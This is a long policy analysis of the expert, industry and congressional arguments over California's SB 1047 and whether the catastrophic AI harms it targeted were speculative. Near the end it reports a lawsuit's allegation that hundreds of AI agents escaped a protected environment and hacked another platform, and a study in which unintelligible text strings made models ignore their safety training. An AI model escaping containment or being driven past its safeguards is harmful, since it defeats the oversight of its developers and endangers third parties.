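*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) directly addresses the objection that the harms the bill targets are speculative. The four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 7 August, while the bill was still in the Assembly. Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, and Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

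Some AI investors had said that the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". The professors answered that the risks were "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary". A risk can meet that standard without being more likely than not. For example, a one percent chance of a terrible attack might justify precautions if they were cheap. The professors conceded that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, and claimed only "a real possibility" that some could emerge within years rather than decades.

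The signers' claim depended on how burdensome the precautions were, so much of the letter was about how little the bill required. Companies would not need a license or advance permission to train a model, would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, and would assess their own risks. Lessig's knowledge of law was more relevant to these points than the other three signers' knowledge of AI.

One of the professors' arguments was weak. They wrote that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should have no trouble with being held accountable for them, but a company certain that its model was harmless could still have to pay for tests, records and auditors. The professors also predicted that striking out the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake "within a year", once the next generation of models arrived. This was the closest any of the documents came to a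 forecast with a date, although what counts as a clear mistake is open to dispute.

Eight days later Bengio defended the bill again, in response to an article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, called the risks "foreseeable" but said little to show that they were. He argued mainly by analogy with medicines, aircraft and food, where the public does not let companies "grade their own homework". The bill he was praising also relied on developers' own assessments, though its outside audits would have partly addressed that problem. His one example of actual harm was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. He used it to show that a company cannot take back a model after releasing it, but it was not evidence that a model might cause mass casualties.

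Fortune disclosed at the end of the article that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it. The magazine did not explain the word, which could mean anything from introducing Bengio to an editor to helping with the draft. Bengio had signed the extinction statement more than eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so there is no reason to doubt that the views were his own. But they reached readers with help from the office of the bill's author.

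The last of the four documents appeared on 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill. The signers included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's xAI. The group wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They added that it was feasible for companies to test for these dangers.

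| Date | Signers | Harms named | Words about likelihood | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | More than 350 AI executives, researchers and others | Human extinction | None | A global priority |
| 4 June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | From inequality to human extinction | "potentially" | Four commitments from AI companies |
| 7 August 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons, other catastrophes | "probable and significant enough" | SB 1047 |
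| 9 September 2024 | About 120 current and former staff of AI companies | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | "may soon" | SB 1047 |

The two groups that wrote in support of the bill named smaller harms than extinction and said a little more about likelihood. All the signers agreed that the harms would be terrible, but legislators could see for themselves that an engineered plague would be bad. They needed experts to tell them how likely one was, and the signers were vague about that. The signers may have had very different probabilities in mind, as the AI researchers in the surveys did.

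### What the signers knew and what they stood to gain

The four documents were also less independent of one another than they look. Hinton signed or endorsed all four, and Bengio and Russell each signed or endorsed three, so legislators were partly hearing from the same people several times.

Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's models, which qualifies them to judge how capable the next ones might be. But whether a more capable model leads to a disaster also depends on other factors, such as whether a would-be poisoner has the materials and laboratory skill, or how well a utility has protected itself against cyberattacks. Experts on pandemics and nuclear science also signed the 2023 statement, but at one sentence long, it was too short to explain these factors.

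Company staff had a different advantage because they could see unreleased models and internal test results. But if the June letter was right about confidentiality agreements, they could not publish what they had seen, so outsiders could not check their claims.

Some critics thought that AI makers' warnings were partly advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Cheddar reported that these critics also complained that such talk drew attention away from rules for existing problems. Advertising may explain the chief executives' warnings, but it does not explain why OpenAI employees would publicly support a law that OpenAI opposed. It also does not explain the warnings of Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak more openly about AI's risks, as Fortune (2023) reported that May.

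Sam Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, and a year later his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 on the ground that it would slow innovation. A person can think a danger deserves priority and still dislike a particular law, so supporters could not count every signature on the statement as support for the bill.

The center that organized the statement also had an interest, as the parent of one of the bill's sponsors. The Senate committee did not mention this connection when it presented the statement as evidence. Still, the signatures were real, and most of the signers had no part in drafting the bill.

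### Eminent researchers on the other side

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. TIME listed him and Li among the bill's vocal opponents. Both had interests of their own, LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist and Li through her new $1 billion company, which had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. Anyone who discounts Bengio's article because a senator's office helped with it should discount LeCun's and Li's objections for similar reasons.

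A year earlier, in July 2023, a group of other experts based mostly in Britain published an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'", insisting that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). They also called for strong regulation and a code of conduct. Experts who dismissed extinction could therefore still want rules for AI companies, and Altman's company fought this bill even though he had warned of extinction.

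The Senate committee's reply to the Chamber of Progress quoted only one side of this split. If it had quoted both, it could not have settled the matter by authority, because prizes and citations do not show which of two eminent researchers is right. The split did not favor the opponents either, because when leading researchers disagree about whether the next models will be dangerous, a confident assurance of safety deserves no more trust than a confident warning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 2024 analysis with a warning of extinction. By the time it analyzed SB 53, it was writing of an "evidence dilemma", the problem of having to make rules before good evidence exists.

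### The warnings in court

By 2026, campaigners were citing the companies' warnings as evidence of hypocrisy. After dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about the threats from AI, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said they had fought regulation "tooth and nail" and now wanted to "cry for help", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

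On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). SB 1047 would have let development continue under safeguards. The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

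Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with warnings by the heads of the AI companies. Supporters of SB 1047 had quoted some of the same people as experts in 2024, but the plaintiffs quote them as defendants. The plaintiffs allege that the companies knowingly built dangerous technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The warnings can support that claim even if the executives misjudged the odds, because they are good evidence of what the companies knew or believed.

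It is weaker evidence that the danger is real. The plaintiffs seem to recognize this, because they add that the "defendants are not wrong" and cite independent experts. They also begin with recent events, above all a July 2026 incident in which, they say, hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Supporters of SB 1047 had no comparable events to cite.

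The plaintiffs stretch some of the quotations. They write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of everyone on Earth. Of the leaders quoted in the opening pages, only Amodei gives a number. He puts the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent, a phrase that could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, and he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke only of "important concerns", such as misuse and keeping control of superintelligence.

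In the papers it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning was not a forecast. But Anthropic had little to gain from frightening people who were about to buy its shares.

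## Investors, companies and researchers who opposed the bill

Opponents of SB 1047 held three easily confused views of catastrophic harm. Some called the danger imaginary, in which case no law was needed. Some thought it possible but said nobody had demonstrated it, which would justify research and perhaps patience. Others accepted that it was real but considered the bill the wrong way to deal with it, which would mean a better bill was needed. Many opponents moved between these views, sometimes in the same letter.

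### Investors and trade groups

The technology industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) came closest to denying the danger outright. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, it complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and wrote that such nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". It gave no reasons for this judgment and did not mention biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, the harms the bill listed first.

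The association made a better argument when it pointed out that nobody could truly know before training what a model would be able to do, so developers had no sound way to make the "positive safety determination" in the early version of the bill. But this argument weakens the denial, because a developer who cannot predict what a model will do cannot promise that it will be harmless.

Statements from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) varied by speaker. In the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, general partner Midha (2024) said that legislators were fixated on "entirely non-existent concerns" and that the safety worries were "largely science fiction and theoretical". He also made the weaker claim that it was "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. He conceded that AI might help attackers work faster and on a larger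 scale, but said that their methods, such as targeted phishing, would stay the same. This argument about marginal risk leaves out the new damage an old method could do if AI let one person use it against a million targets.

Six weeks later the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener and did not mention science fiction. In the letter, a16z (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" but described the bill's benefits to the state as "essentially nil". Ramaswamy argued that federal law already banned weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so another law aimed at AI would add little. Those bans punish the attacker, however, while SB 1047 dealt with the precautions a developer should take before an attack.

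Midha wanted the state to pursue malicious users and impose "zero liability at the model layer". This approach has a weakness that Astral Codex Ten later raised when it asked whether al-Qaeda, if it fine-tuned a model for terrorism, would comply with California regulations.

The firm, which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, devoted much of its letter to start-ups. It argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect them for long, since several had raised well over that amount from investors to pay for training. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model, not to money raised. The firm also counted three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Their developers had used that much computing to train them from scratch, but the threshold applied only to further training of a model that the bill already covered.

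Midha and the firm both compared the bill to old export controls on supercomputers, which would now cover an ordinary phone. The comparison is a valid objection to a limit based on computing power alone, but not to a minimum cost, because cheaper computing makes that minimum harder to reach. Midha had a fair point that the cost rule left questions open, such as whether salaries and data counted. The final text settled that question by excluding both.

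Y Combinator, a San Francisco program that invests in very young companies, organized a letter in June that about 140 AI start-ups signed. As quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, the signers wanted a "balanced approach" that protected society from "potential harm", and they did not call the danger imaginary. They thought responsibility belonged to "those who abuse these tools", and warned that a penalty for perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

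Wiener (2024) answered both investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the claim about jail "categorically false", since perjury requires a knowing lie and not just a wrong prediction made in good faith. Ramaswamy replied that executives would still have to swear to a judgment about vague risks, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable disaster, which would make the documents less informative. Both points have some force. Wiener was right about what counts as perjury, but an innocent executive can still fear a prosecutor who disagrees. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, which ended this part of the dispute.

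The investors had exaggerated the bill's reach, but Wiener, the bill's author, understated it when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Three weeks later Anthropic (2024), in a letter friendlier to the bill than either investor had been, described the same provisions as allowing the state to seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

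Several opponents also wrote as if the bill demanded perfect safety. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed hazards. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse before training, and called this an application of the precautionary principle. But the version that Ramaswamy quoted in August required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy complained that nobody could tell what the phrase meant if it did not mean certainty. That criticism is more accurate, and the change to "reasonable care" later that month partly addressed it.

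Other business groups took the middle position that the danger was possible but unproven. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted an "important and appropriate role" for government in reducing potential risks but called the bill's requirements "premature". NetChoice, another trade association, wrote of "hypothetical risks" and said safety science was still at an early stage.

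### What the researchers believed

Yann LeCun was the most dismissive of the well-known scientists. According to Longterm Wiki's *Meta's Yann LeCun Says Worries About AI's Existential Threat Are 'Complete B.S.'*, his reason is that today's language models lack fundamental capabilities. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, reporting his dispute with Hinton in September 2024, said he believed such fears could harm open research and were premature, which does not rule out a later danger.

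LeCun's reasoning also concerns existential risk, which was not the bill's subject. If he was right about what language models lack, there is less reason to worry about the third kind of critical harm, in which a model acts largely on its own. His reasoning applies much less to human attackers who use a model as a tool.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher who publishes a weekly newsletter, made all three claims at different times. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he argued from uncertainty, writing that "even leading AI researchers aren't sure what harms models might cause or enable", and asked how a team of developers could then certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Later, after the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that he hoped legislators would find it harder to pass laws "based on science fiction rather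 than science". But if leading researchers are unsure what harms a model might cause, they cannot be sure that the serious ones are fiction.

Ng objected mainly to the bill's remedy, because he thought regulators should control applications, such as a medical product, rather than the underlying technology. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he called it "practically impossible" for a developer to ensure that nobody would use a model to cause $500 million of damage. He also feared that a jury would judge a developer's safeguards years later, by standards that had since changed. A reasonable care standard does not remove that problem, which doctors and engineers also face. Ng supported other measures, including a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, watermarks on generated content and more spending on safety research.

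His worry about open source (software and models that anyone may download and change) was more specific. Volunteers who earn nothing from a model cannot pay for auditors, lawyers or lobbyists. The bill's cost thresholds exempted almost all of them, but a large company such as Meta might stop publishing its weights if it had to answer for what strangers did with them, which would leave volunteers with less to build on. Wiener replied mainly that the duty to shut models down ended once a model had left the developer's possession. His reply did not address the developer's remaining duty of care for derivatives.

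Fei-Fei Li never said that catastrophic risk was imaginary or even unlikely, although her article is often counted among the denials. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) called the bill "well-meaning" and said it would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". The only harms she named were bias and deepfakes, which SB 1047 was not written to address. She gave no opinion on engineered viruses or attacks on the power grid, so opponents who cited her as a skeptic of those dangers went beyond the text.

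Li was sure that the bill would do harm. She wrote that it would hold the original developer liable for misuse that it could not foresee, that a mandatory "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", and that the bill would deal "a death knell to academic AI". Academic AI would suffer, she argued, because students and professors depend on models that others release. She conceded that universities' own models fell below the threshold, but feared that they would cross it if public funding grew.

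Bengio answered Li in the same magazine, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to her point by point. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus argued that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, not predictions of every use of a model. He also doubted that a company able to spend $100 million on a training run was "little tech", and noted that Li proposed nothing to address mass-casualty attacks.

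Marcus and Wiener said the kill switch requirement exempted open models once they had left the developer's control. Ramaswamy argued that the words about control in the July text limited the duty only for derivatives, so it still applied to every original covered model. The final text settled the matter by requiring developers to be able to stop only the copies they controlled. Li's objection may have had some basis in the drafting when she published it on 6 August, but it did not apply to the bill that reached Newsom.

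Opponents also cited academics. The California Chamber of Commerce's article *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* listed faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, including Berkeley and Los Angeles, among the signers of a statement against the bill. The article did not give their reasons, so their signatures do not show whether they doubted the danger or only objected to the bill as a way to address it. The organizers of another appeal, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, described it as a call to "raise the bar" on AI safety laws, so they at least did not oppose such laws in principle.

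Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" in the law school's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* He said that people who feared it were mostly confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence, though he counted autonomous weapons among the real dangers. Like LeCun, he was responding to the fear of machines acting on their own, and his argument does not address a malicious person using a capable model.

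### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two AI companies that explained their views at greatest length accepted that frontier models raised serious safety questions. They disagreed with the bill, and with each other, about who should regulate the models and how.

On 21 August, after the bill had cleared its last committee, OpenAI wrote Wiener a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely and did not call the harms speculative. It objected that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise. It argued that if states competed for the few available specialists, everyone would be worse protected. OpenAI also preferred one federal framework to a "patchwork of state laws", and suggested that states work on hiring bias, deepfakes and infrastructure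 such as data centers.

The argument about expertise is serious, since California had no laboratory for testing whether a model could help design a pathogen. But the argument depends on the federal government doing the job. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported. It described one as backing the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research computing and one as funding education. None of these descriptions included a duty for OpenAI to test a model. The letter also relied on the companies' voluntary commitments and a presidential executive order.

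Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, because Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board in the letter only to say that they should be left to the federal government. Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill could be implemented, but Kwon had not written that.

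Anthropic is the clearest example of an opponent who believed in the danger. In its first letter, sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, the company said it did not support the bill "in its current form". It wrote that present systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that the trend suggested "a strong likelihood" that they soon would be. It added that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

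Anthropic doubted that the state could say what good precautions were. It had spent months writing its own safety framework, the first in the industry, and had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. Regulators with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things. Anthropic therefore proposed replacing most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Each company would design and publish its own safety framework and be required to tell the truth about it. If a weak framework contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

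The company argued that a developer should be treated more strictly than the maker of a laptop used to plan an attack, because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, while a laptop maker cannot prevent the misuse. Li and Midha had argued that it was unfair to hold a developer responsible for someone else's crime.

Anthropic expected deterrence to appeal to "honest skeptics", who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but would be liable if they were wrong. This answers the speculative-harm objection cleverly, because legislators would not have to decide who was right about the danger. But a company can pay only as much as it owns and its insurers will cover, so damages beyond that amount give it little extra reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Deterrence also does nothing about a company that is sincerely but wrongly confident.

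The August amendments gave Anthropic a good part of what it wanted:

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Consider the quality of the safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Included |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform prices | Removed |
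| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophes | Largest penalties limited to actual harm or imminent threats, but court orders available earlier |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
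| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept |
| Remove the open-ended fourth kind of critical harm | Kept, for harms of comparable severity |

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the company now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible "in as little as 1-3 years" and cited its work with experts on biological and cyber defense, without giving results. It still worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with vague terms and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

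Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. News reports and supporters later described Anthropic as a supporter, which is fair only if the description includes the qualifiers "likely" and "not certain". He agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be better in theory, but was concerned that Congress would not act in time. He also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, because until late in the process they had underestimated how much burdensome or illogical rules could harm the cause of safety regulation.

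### Forecasts of economic damage

Opponents who wanted evidence of harm from AI also made confident predictions about harm from the bill. Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation in the state, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Midha said most start-ups would "simply have to relocate". OpenAI warned that engineers would leave California.

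The fullest attempt to support these predictions was a six-page set of slides, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), dated 12 August. The slides appeared on a website of the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill and publicized the results, but they name no client or funder. The consultants concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state".

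The consultants collected figures on the industry's size and value, such as the $27.4 billion that investors put into Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023. These figures show how much California could lose if companies left, but not whether they would leave. Their slides contain no estimate of compliance costs, no count of companies likely to train a covered model, no interviews with companies about their plans and no comparison with an earlier regulation. The consultants admitted that putting a number on the loss was "difficult" and gave none.

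Legal uncertainty linked the two, and the only source the consultants cited for it in the case of start-ups was Midha's interview. They quoted his questions about what counted toward the $100 million and repeated his argument about growing computing power. An investor campaigning against the bill thus supplied the main premise of a study that other opponents then presented as independent analysis. In the summary, the consultants wrote that companies would close or leave, but in the supporting slides they wrote only that moving elsewhere in the United States "could be attractive" and that developers "might not be able to" vouch for their models.

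Some of the numbers were wrong or covered more than AI. The consultants described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is about 132 percent, and CalChamber repeated the mistake. For jobs, the consultants used a statistical category that covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. It had 111,259 workers at 3,496 sites in California. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. The consultants estimated these workers' income tax at $1.86 billion by assuming that every worker filed as a single person.

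The consultants cited 2023 research in which strings of unintelligible text made ChatGPT, Claude and other models ignore their safety training. They took this to mean that a large developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. A supporter could have used the same research to argue for the bill, since it showed that the safeguards companies relied on could fail.

a16z offered somewhat better evidence that companies do move. It pointed out that Tesla and HP had shifted their headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But it did not show that safety regulation had caused any of this, and one of the headlines it cited gave HP's reasons as saving costs and recruiting talent. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union. That is a closer parallel, although the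 headline cited for Apple blamed the EU's "big tech law", which concerns competition, and neither company had moved its headquarters because of it.

A company would gain little by leaving California if the bill still applied to it. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company offering its services to Californians. Ramaswamy said that the text contained no such rule and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Wiener compared the bill with California's privacy law but did not quote a clause that settled whether it applied to companies outside the state. He also gave no figures for his claim that regulation "never" drives technology companies away.

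Anthropic had the most relevant experience of the compliance costs. It had already applied its own framework, which resembled the protocol in the bill, to two major product launches, and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies able to train a covered model. In August it judged the amended bill's compliance burden feasible. Anthropic had an interest in the bill because it had already paid for such precautions and might want its competitors to do the same. Still, it was describing its own costs, while Encina had not estimated any.

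Many opponents' own forecasts were speculative by the standard they applied to the bill. Nobody had observed an exodus caused by an AI safety law, and the prediction rested on the judgment of people with money at stake. Opponents did have firmer grounds for predicting some costs, because compliance always costs something, whereas a catastrophe might never happen. But that falls well short of showing that a large part of the industry would have closed or left.

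Because SB 1047 was vetoed, warnings that it would cause departures from California cannot be tested directly. SB 53 provides only a partial test because it requires much less of companies. By February 2026, both OpenAI, which had warned of departures, and Anthropic had issued frameworks to comply with SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

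## Letters from members of Congress and the studies cited against the risk

In August 2024, Democratic members of Congress from California publicly opposed SB 1047. They were harder for Wiener to dismiss than the investors because they belonged to his party and some had worked on AI policy for years. They also cited research on the risk itself, as did a coalition of trade associations and think tanks later that month.

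### The letters

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she said she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety". But she thought SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

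Lofgren made one claim about priorities and another about evidence, and the first doesn't support the second. Even if biased hiring software is thoroughly documented, that doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The bill also covered harms well short of "existential" ones, since its definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage. In her next sentence, which was much closer to the bill's subject, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and cited an academic paper.

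Her other objections would stand even if the danger were real. She wrote that the standards and tests a developer would need were "significantly underdeveloped", so the bill would hold companies to methods that did not yet exist. That is a serious problem for a regulator but a poor reason to think the risk is low. Some of the evidence was missing because nobody had good tests, and tests too crude to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm can't rule it out either.

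Lofgren also feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for other people's misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. She called the risk of companies avoiding California "not entirely speculative" and, like a16z, pointed to Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe. She liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

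On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They told Newsom that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". They also repeated Lofgren's earlier complaint, now saying that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". The added phrase, "extreme misuse scenarios", describes the bill better, since it covers cases such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon.

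An Assembly committee passed the bill the same day, and Wiener accepted several amendments that Anthropic had suggested, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The eight members had criticized a text that was about to change. Khanna had already issued his own statement warning that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without addressing legitimate concerns about AI, according to the summary in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

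Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported. She was the most powerful Democrat to oppose it, but her judgment of the bill adds no evidence about the risk. Politico had reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat once Pelosi retired. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

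Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They welcomed the amendments, especially the new public reporting requirements, but still opposed the bill. Twelve days earlier their objection had been about human extinction, but they no longer mentioned existential risk. They now objected to the harms the bill listed, saying it put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that people could already demonstrate, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography.

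They also repeated a proposal from the letter to Newsom about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone building such a weapon needs physical tools and materials, so they wanted federal rules to control those. A California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could download. They thus accepted that people might try to build weapons with AI but argued that the bill would not stop them. This is a good argument about pathogens, which someone has to grow in a laboratory, but it does not help with cyberattacks, the bill's second kind of critical harm, because an attacker needs little more than a computer.

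Finally, they argued that the federal interest was large enough for California to defer to Congress. They noted that this was an exception for them, since they had defended the state's privacy and clean air rules against federal override. Lofgren repeated the point when she praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked members who had sought the veto to lead on passing federal versions of the parts of SB 1047 they had liked. The following year, when House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, California House Democrats wrote that it would "decimate the good work" of California and other states.

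### The paper on open models

Lofgren cited a paper about open models to support her phrase "little scientific evidence." In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the benefits and risks to society when a developer publishes a model's weights. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt for their own uses. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities, and a few worked at organizations with a stake in openness, such as Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face.

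They ran no trials to see whether a model helps an attacker. They reviewed earlier research, using a six-step framework for judging marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with it.
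6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework's example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords. A model may write very convincing phishing emails, but if spam filters catch them as well as they catch emails written by people, the model adds little risk. Applying the framework means measuring the difference a model makes, which is harder than measuring what it can produce.

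Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of biological weapons and of cyberattacks both lacked the fourth step, evidence of added risk. The biological study had shown that an open model could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet.

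The paper cautioned that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, and that its gaps meant only that it was "insufficient evidence to demonstrate" an increased risk. This leaves open whether the risk is high or low. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, likewise summarized the paper as finding the current evidence "lacking" in many cases.

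The paper does offer evidence in two places that a risk was low. In one, it worked through all six steps for automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk from open models to be low at the time. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use models to find and repair the same flaws. The judgment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. It covered only this kind of cyber threat, and the paper said that creating malware needed a separate analysis.

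The other place is a footnote citing two 2024 studies, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. These studies would have been better sources for Lofgren's sentence than the paper's main finding. But they tested the models available at the time, and SB 1047 was mostly about future models.

In another footnote, Kapoor and colleagues say they did not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Lofgren did not cite them on existential risk specifically, but their paper does not support her whole paragraph. It does support her well on deepfakes. They found that open models had already added considerably to the problem of sexual images made without consent, which has real victims and no easy defense.

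Their advice to policymakers was also close to hers. They wanted governments to fund independent research first and consider further measures if it showed a significant added risk. They thought that heavy regulatory burdens on open developers needed strong justification, and that these developers might be unable to take responsibility for what strangers did with their models. So Lofgren could fairly cite them for caution about regulating open models. Her phrase "little scientific evidence" was accurate if she meant that few studies had established the danger, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that scientists had looked for the danger and found it small.

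### The federal report on open weights

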